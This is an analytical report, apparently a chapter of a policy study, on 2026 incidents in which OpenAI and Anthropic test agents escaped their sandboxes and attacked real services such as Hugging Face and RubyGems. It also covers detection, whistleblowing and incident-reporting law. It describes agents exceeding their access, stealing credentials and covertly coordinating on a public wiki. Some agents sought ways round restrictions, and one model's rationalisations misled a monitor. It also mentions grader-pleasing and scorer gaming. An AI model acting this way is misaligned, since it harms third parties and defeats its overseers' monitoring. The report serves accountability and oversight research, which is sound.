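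Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI system. A language model sorts the company's security logs, and a combination of signals flagged the break-in, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents entered the production systems on Saturday 11 July, and Dubach, a blogger who summarised Hugging Face's later timeline, writes that the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July. That was quick compared with the other cases in this section, but the agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from one server process to administrator-level control of several groups of machines. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend coverage had been weak.

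Hugging Face's staff first tried to reconstruct the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, which they ran on their own computers. With it they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days they would normally have expected. The refusals hindered the investigation but did not affect detection of the attack, and Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost. A victim without the staff or hardware to run such a model would have lost more time.

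In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the company's fuller reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Its investigators recovered these actions from logs the agents had left on an outside machine. Much of the sequence would have been harder to establish if the agents had erased those logs.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI conference talk, implies that OpenAI made contact on the 16th.) The disclosure described a swarm of agents working from short-lived test machines, apparently with software built for security research. OpenAI's responders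 had seen something similar on 27 June. The resemblance is much easier to see in hindsight, as Wohlstetter found with the signals before Pearl Harbor. Many organisations run agents of that kind, and whoever contacted Hugging Face may not have known about the June alert.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, shortly after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. It concerned unusual use of access rights inside OpenAI's own research network, which its agents were now attacking. This activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's monitoring never detected that intrusion. The company learned of it because the agents later triggered an alert on OpenAI's own network.

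Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Agents had read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, which had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials. But depending on their permissions, such credentials can let an intruder switch off sensors or feed them false data. The tool would then become a channel that gives false information, of the kind Bayraktar and Lai studied, and a lack of alerts would not show that nothing was wrong. One safeguard is a second monitor with separate credentials, and OpenAI now argues that prevention and detection controls must be independent of one another.

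OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI by comparing evidence. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The two companies had collected their evidence separately, so the match was strong corroboration. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

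The detection delay depends on which problem is counted. The break-in itself went undetected for at most about two days at Hugging Face and nine at OpenAI. Agents began escaping to the internet on 26 May, and OpenAI took 55 days to understand how far the problem had gone, although a team had seen the behaviour almost at once.

### OpenAI's explanation and its new rules for halting a run

OpenAI says it responded late mainly because it had not extended its usual safeguards and monitors to these tests and because its staff did not escalate early warnings properly. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary, published the same day, 26 August, uses "should" instead of "could".

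The decision of 27 June remains the least explained part of the case. OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out every warning from May and June. More may emerge from law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

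OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a training or test run. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders can end the run. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company was also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers, and on tools to halt all runs of a given test or type of agent at once.

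Under the new 30-minute rule, a severe alert stops the activity unless somebody can show that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, then even if the page had taken the full half-hour to reach responders, they would have paused the runs by about 13:03 UTC, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

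It is less clear what the rule would have changed on 27 June. The responders knew that the alert was genuine, in that agents were probing the network, but they judged that this did not require a halt. The answer depends on whether staff may call an alert false because the behaviour seems normal for a hacking test. OpenAI is drawing up a list of triggers that require escalation whatever the responder thinks. The list is planned to include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round boundaries, and the June activity would have met at least the first.

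OpenAI also states that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour, so the test shows how well they would catch a repeat. They could perform much worse on an unfamiliar problem. OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate. If most severe alerts are false, the people answering them at night will learn to find reasons to dismiss them within the half-hour.

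### Anthropic's unread transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which a model might have had internet access. Staff stopped all cyber tests that day and had identified three intrusions by 24 July. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

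All three incidents occurred in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they did. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

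The transcripts contained clear warnings. In all four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the company, the model wrote at some point that the system was real. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then concluded that the internet wasn't real. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The public registry's security system removed the harmful package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the episode only from its own review.

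Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Sampling was a poor way to find events this rare. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved an intrusion, so reviewers who checked a random 5 per cent of runs and recognised every intrusion they saw would have had about a 26 per cent chance of catching at least one. Checking network logs for any outside connection would have been simpler, because machines meant to be sealed should have had none.

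Anthropic later revised its first explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the models' behaviour. It said the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. The main evidence was that the models had often written this in their chains of thought. In September Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

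The revision rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript after editing the evidence it could see. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, it should have held back when given better evidence that the internet was real. Such evidence made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour barely changed until the researchers made the evidence unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that judged individual results from the incident, without seeing what came before, were much more likely than the original to take them as signs of a real system.

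Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Neither account establishes what the models "believed", if that is the right word, and Anthropic calls the evidence from inside the models weak. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

A model's stated justifications can also mislead a monitor that reads them. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because repeated references to a simulation led it to classify the actions as permitted. When researchers hid the chain of thought and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

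Hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not always help. With the unreleased research model, the same monitor raised a flag only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, and the actions and results alone did not trigger one. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises a flag. That would have caught both incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms.

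The July review had also missed a case because the automated search that selected transcripts overlooked a set in which the models had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a fourth intrusion in that set, dating from January, about seven months earlier. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Repeated attempts to stop are an easily detected and fairly specific sign of a broken test, and a simple count of them could have raised an alert.

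Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the seven runs that made up the four known incidents, and nothing else as serious. That is about one such run per 69 million transcripts searched, or one per 1.3 million flagged. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute without stopping would need more than 17 years to read them all.

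The search found all four known cases again, which is some evidence that it works. But the reviewers knew what those cases looked like, and the second-stage reviewer was a Claude model checking the work of other Claude models. A monitor built on one Claude model had already accepted Mythos 5's excuses. If the reviewing model has the same weakness, it would tend to miss intrusions that came with a persuasive explanation, so the clean result is weaker evidence than 481 million transcripts might suggest.

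By the end of August, Anthropic had put a live classifier on its internal cyber tests. When a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It looks for departures from the test rather than for hacking itself, which avoids the problem with the customer filters. Anthropic also asked outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, and to run a continuous monitor set up with a list of the targets in scope. In Anthropic's later trials, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, though these trials too used known cases.

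Even with better detection, people still have to decide what a flag means. In February Anthropic's staff noticed a model in training writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, a sign that it was learning to please its graders. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. By spring the company was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them, and flagged tasks piled up awaiting a human decision. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use as faulty. Even after that overhaul, Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing flags.

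## Discovery by outsiders and warnings from staff

Hugging Face caught its intruders because it had security staff and an AI system sorting its logs. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had left traces at two services with far fewer people defending them, a registry of free software and an almost abandoned wiki. People at both noticed the traces within days. Neither case became public as an AI problem until September.

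### The RubyGems flood of May 2026

RubyGems is a registry where Ruby programmers share packages of code called gems. On 11 May 2026, a monitoring product from the security company Mend.io flagged more than 120 suspicious new gems. Maciej Mensfeld, a Mend.io employee who is also on the RubyGems security team, removed them. Mend.io's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* reports that thousands of new accounts uploaded many more the next day. RubyGems closed registration for four days, and Mensfeld announced "a major malicious attack".

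The alert came quickly by the usual measures. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the earliest gem to 5 May, six days before the alert.

Outsiders struggled to explain the purpose of the flood. Many of the gems collected public meeting calendars and committee papers from the websites of London councils. Edwards (2026), in *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, suggested registry spam, an experimental worm, a deliberate test of how registries can be abused, or an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage. The scraper explanation was close to the truth, but Edwards believed a person had written the scraper. He read one choice of command as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship", and the use of three access keys as a plan to survive the loss of one. Mend.io concluded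 that "someone planned this". Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* treated the flood as an attempt to steal data from the people who run the registry.

RubyGems was more careful. Marty Haught of Ruby Central, the non-profit behind the registry, described a coordinated spam campaign and named no culprit. According to Xakep's *Регистрация в RubyGems приостановлена из-за массовой атаки* (2026), Mensfeld wrote that he had a bad feeling that something more complex lay behind the campaign, but that he had no evidence, only a researcher's intuition.

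These were sensible interpretations at the time. Human criminals constantly attack software registries, and that same week malware was spreading through npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Skilled code used to suggest a skilled programmer, but language models now write such code too, so the quality of the code no longer helps much in telling whether a person or an agent wrote it.

Even the size of the flood is uncertain.

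| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mend.io | Gems flagged in the first wave, 11 May | More than 120 |
| Edwards | Gems and versions linked to the council scraping, by 13 May | 155 |
| RubyGems | Malicious gems removed by 13 May | More than 500 |
| Kitts and colleagues | Gems that agents submitted on 11–12 May | More than 2,000 |
| Mend.io | Gems uploaded after the first wave | Tens of thousands |

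The smaller figures cover a single wave or a single type of gem. The gap between the two largest is harder to explain. Kitts and colleagues used only publicly available gems, so they may have missed some that RubyGems had deleted. Mend.io gave no exact count, and it sells the monitoring product it praises in its account. The figure of 2,000 is safer because other people can check it.

### A message board on a German wiki

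The Hugging Face break-in prompted a small group of researchers from the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit led by Sydney Von Arx, to look for other stray agents on the public internet. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes how they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, to suggest kinds of software in which agents might have left text, and then searched for examples. One find was DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

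Agents began posting links on a public wiki on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator cleaned up what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, sharing answers to timed web-research tasks and tips for getting round restrictions. When they noticed the moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Most reports put the total at more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages, posted under 3,700 names.

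About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, but anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Visitors with links to OpenAI had also looked at the wiki shortly before the edits stopped, which was a better clue. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found the activity and ended it. The edits might also have stopped because the test had finished, though that would not explain the visits.

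Nightingale published on Friday 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own after Reuters reported the findings. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI replied that it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Willison calls this denial narrow because it covers only the lawyers and not the decision to stay silent.

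If OpenAI's staff did stop the agents on 22 June, someone at the company knew about the problem 74 days before the public did. That is consistent with Reuters' report of "weeks", because an engineer who ends a misbehaving run may not tell an executive.

OpenAI responded the next day in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes in full. The company said it had historically treated misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as a research question to cover in publications about its models. It said it had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident, but considered the wiki case similar to examples of unintended internet use that it had already described. It also said that neither OpenAI nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such events, and promised a framework within weeks.

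This defence has some merit, because models cheat in training so often that publishing every case would bury the important ones. But OpenAI was judging whether the behaviour was new to researchers, and outsiders needed to know where it had happened and what traces it left. Those details proved very useful within hours of Nightingale's report, when Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave its data to his own AI agent and found further sites with the same odd names and phrases. He was also the first to notice that the agents had probably used RubyGems.

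### Linking the flood to OpenAI

On 11 September, three of the four researchers behind the wiki report published their analysis of the gems. Software that detects AI-written text rated the samples they tested as entirely machine-made. This result pointed to agents, but not to any particular company. Hundreds of gems had "oai" in their names, 15 listed "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address beginning "openaixyz".

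The gems also resembled the wiki posts. The agents that uploaded gems in June had requested 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May uploaders sought different files of a similar kind, and 1,397 gems mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. In a post on the findings dated 12 September 2026, Willison calls this resemblance the most convincing clue. It is also the hardest to fake, because a prankster could have typed "oai" in May but could not easily have matched the wiki agents' list of files in June without knowing about a message board that researchers found months later.

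The two reports share most of their authors, so the second could not independently confirm the first. Independent confirmation came from OpenAI, which said that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* wrongly credits the researchers' report to RubyGems, which would lead a reader to think that RubyGems itself had identified OpenAI's agents as responsible.

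The agents' activity was not all benign, since on 12 May they also tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that RubyGems did not know about. The RubyGems team found the flaw independently in July and repaired it. By then, the attempts had been recorded in public files for more than two months, and a closer look at them could have led to an earlier repair. The team's reviews found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, although Kitts and colleagues say they cannot rule that out.

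RubyGems detected the flood and closed registration within a day, which was the right step whoever was responsible. But nobody was warned that a developer had lost track of its agents until someone identified the source, 122 days after the closure.

A maintainer might have had enough evidence in May to justify emailing OpenAI. Suppose the maintainer thought that one such flood in 1,000 came from an AI developer's agents, and that names containing "oai" were 50 times as likely from OpenAI's agents as from anybody else. The names would then raise the probability that OpenAI's agents were responsible to about 5 per cent. That is too low for a public accusation but high enough for an email, which takes almost no effort. An email on 13 May would have arrived one day after the first note appeared on the agents' internal message board, and two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents went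 on to upload another five gems in late May and 83 on 18 June.

OpenAI was better placed to make the link because it had the agents' transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* quotes Nightingale's understanding that the company never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison suggests that OpenAI may still not have found the episode in its logs, or may have found it and decided not to contact RubyGems. If OpenAI had not found it, victims cannot assume that a developer's silence means its agents were not involved.

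Volunteers have kept looking, and by 10 September a group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were a handful of posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes stronger evidence from Vanderbilt University's public traffic statistics, which showed agents requesting one news page tens of thousands of times.

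This kind of search gets harder after each success. Since 4 September, anyone has been able to read about the agents' names and habits and imitate them. A post from June containing "oai" is still good evidence, but the same post from October could be a joke. Reliable dates therefore matter, and some public records contain wrong ones. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for the wiki case, both with AI-written summaries. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the takeover to spring 2024.

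### What staff can see, and whom they may tell

Nightingale's researchers had the edits, the account names and the visitor records, but they could not see the models' chains of thought and could only guess what OpenAI knew. Reuters learned about that from people inside the company. Employees can see alerts that a manager dismissed, tests of unreleased models, and arguments about whether to investigate. They may also understand a warning sign months before any harm occurs outside the company.

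Several things discourage AI companies' employees from speaking publicly about problems. Their contracts treat most of the relevant information as confidential, and a large part of their pay may be in shares that they can sell only when the company arranges a sale. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they protect reports of illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories did not involve breaking the law.

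California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing or contractually silencing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the breach or danger exists. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and other covered employees with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

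Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

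SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a strange message board may not qualify. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee worried about the wiki would have struggled to show that. They might have done better to argue that OpenAI had broken its own published safety framework, which the act requires large developers to follow. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only for suspected breaches of the law. SB 53 does not list journalists or outside researchers among the recipients of protected disclosures.

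The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous. Unlike with an anonymous letter, officials can ask them questions through an encrypted inbox, so a vague first report can become a checkable one. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the directive works through the laws of EU member states, so an employee in San Francisco who uses the channel may not be protected.

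The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover reports of dangers to public safety as well as breaches of law, allow disclosure to regulators and members of Congress, and stop employers from using contracts to remove these rights. An employee dismissed for such a report could seek reinstatement and double back pay. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

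### Dismissals, resignations and unnamed sources

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside group that had examined the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

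Both sides could be describing the facts accurately, since a researcher can break a rule on sensitive information while doing legitimate safety work. It would help to see the messages, the rule as it stood when they were sent, and what happened to other employees who shared similar material for reasons the company preferred, but none of that is public. Even if Korbak's account is entirely right, SB 53 might not protect the conversations with METR, which is not among the act's protected recipients. Whatever prompted the dismissals, colleagues who are unsure what they may share now have reason to tell outside evaluators less.

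Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) covers his resignation and the surge of public attention that followed. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

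Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that a person means what they say, but weaker evidence that they are right. A general warning also gives a regulator little to investigate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models to be low-risk. People who agree that the danger is grave can therefore disagree about whether anything is wrong today. In October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. If many do, fewer people will remain inside who would recognise a problem and report it.

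Employees who want to keep their jobs may speak to journalists anonymously. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

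When a news story cites "many" employees, readers can't tell how many there were or how many had seen the tests themselves. Ten employees who heard about one alarming result at the same meeting provide little more evidence than one witness. Worried employees may also be more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. If a claim leaves out the model, the date and the test because those details might identify the source, the company can't easily rebut it.

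Reporters can reduce some of these doubts before publishing. They verify a source's job, ask how the source knows, request documents, look for a second person who did not learn of the matter from the first, and ask the company to respond to the allegation. Independent evidence helped support Reuters' account of the wiki. Its sources said that OpenAI had known for weeks, and the wiki's visitor records, which did not depend on those sources, also suggested that it had. The claim that lawyers had resisted a wider inquiry had no such support from outside the company, and OpenAI denied it.

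Authorities can go further because they can demand documents and question people under oath. Alabama's attorney general, who has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, could ask for records showing who visited the wiki in June and whom they told. An investigator checking the claims in Axios would want the test results, the incident tickets and the minutes of any release decision. Even an anonymous source can make such a request much easier to write by naming the test and the week it ran.

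## Legal duties to report incidents

An attorney general can subpoena a company only after learning that something may be wrong. Legislators pass reporting laws so that companies tell officials about a problem before a victim, a researcher or an unnamed employee does. That seldom happened in 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, points out that several jurisdictions already had such laws. Yet the public learned of the recent rogue-agent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI firms' own announcements.

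### Who must report, and from when

California and the European Union already require incident reporting, and New York will from 1 January 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time, with the same reporting deadline as New York's law and essentially the same trigger.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU AI Act: Article 55 | EU AI Act: Article 73 |
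|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 | In effect, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
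| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems |

California requires little information in an incident report. Under the text of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later, so it can file before it finishes investigating. When the deadline is 24 hours, it must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links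 to a portal that members of the public can also use. The state must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour deadline one of the act's marked departures from California's law, which New York otherwise mostly followed. IRMI lists the same four items for a report, and notes that the state's attorney general enforces the act and private parties cannot sue under it.

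The EU's AI Act covers more developers than California's law because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, whereas California's threshold is 10²⁶. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets deadlines for the Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

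In July 2026, the EU postponed its AI Act rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing EU product-safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay applies to Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 73, which covers the reporting of serious incidents, is in Chapter IX, so it formally already applies. But Chapter III, section 1 determines which systems are high-risk, and until it takes effect Article 73 applies to practically no systems. Many guides still give August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, as did the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) before the postponement.

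The Commission's draft guidance listed early warning for authorities among the purposes of Article 73, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* (2025). The postponement delays that warning by at least 16 months. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that a single system causes a single event, and for giving users, academics and civil society no structured way to report. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. None of the companies would have had an obvious incident of its own to report.

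California and the EU both keep incident reports from the public. California's SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. Officials may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list does not include companies that might be hit next. An anonymous summary the following year would not have helped the RubyGems maintainers, who needed to know in May whose agents were flooding their registry.

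### The Hugging Face break-in under each definition

California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
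2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the incident doesn't fit the most obvious reporting category, which requires "death or bodily injury", because nobody was hurt. It doesn't fit the category for catastrophic risks either, because the damage was far below the act's $1 billion threshold.

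Only the deception clause is debatable. It may apply because agents had tried to fool the test's automatic scorer, and ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, and someone would still have to judge that the episode materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has an interest in deciding that the risk did not materially rise.

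The result would probably be the same in New York, because its final definition is so close to California's. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a broader earlier version, with a duty to report signs that a model might do critical harm. Its examples include a model acting on its own without a user's request, which is much closer to what OpenAI's agents did. The earlier version also required a company to report within 72 hours of learning facts that supported a reasonable belief in an incident, so the company could not have postponed the deadline by waiting for certainty.

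In the EU, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face break-in too. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, which is serious harm to property only on a broad reading of the term.

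OpenAI nevertheless notified the EU authorities. The most likely reason is the code of practice, whose category of serious cybersecurity breaches closely fits the case. The Commission's non-binding guidelines also count such breaches as serious incidents. The code also makes reporting easier by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that this statement helps explain a second OpenAI filing, about the German wiki. Nobody died in that case, no infrastructure failed, and filling a little-used website with agents' notes hardly counts as serious harm to property.

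The EU received two reports that its law may not have required, but it is unclear how early either one came. Three days after Nightingale's researchers published their findings, the Commission confirmed that it had received the wiki report but would not say when. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure on Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. That response may lead companies to write fuller reports, or to file only when they must.

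### A deadline that starts at discovery

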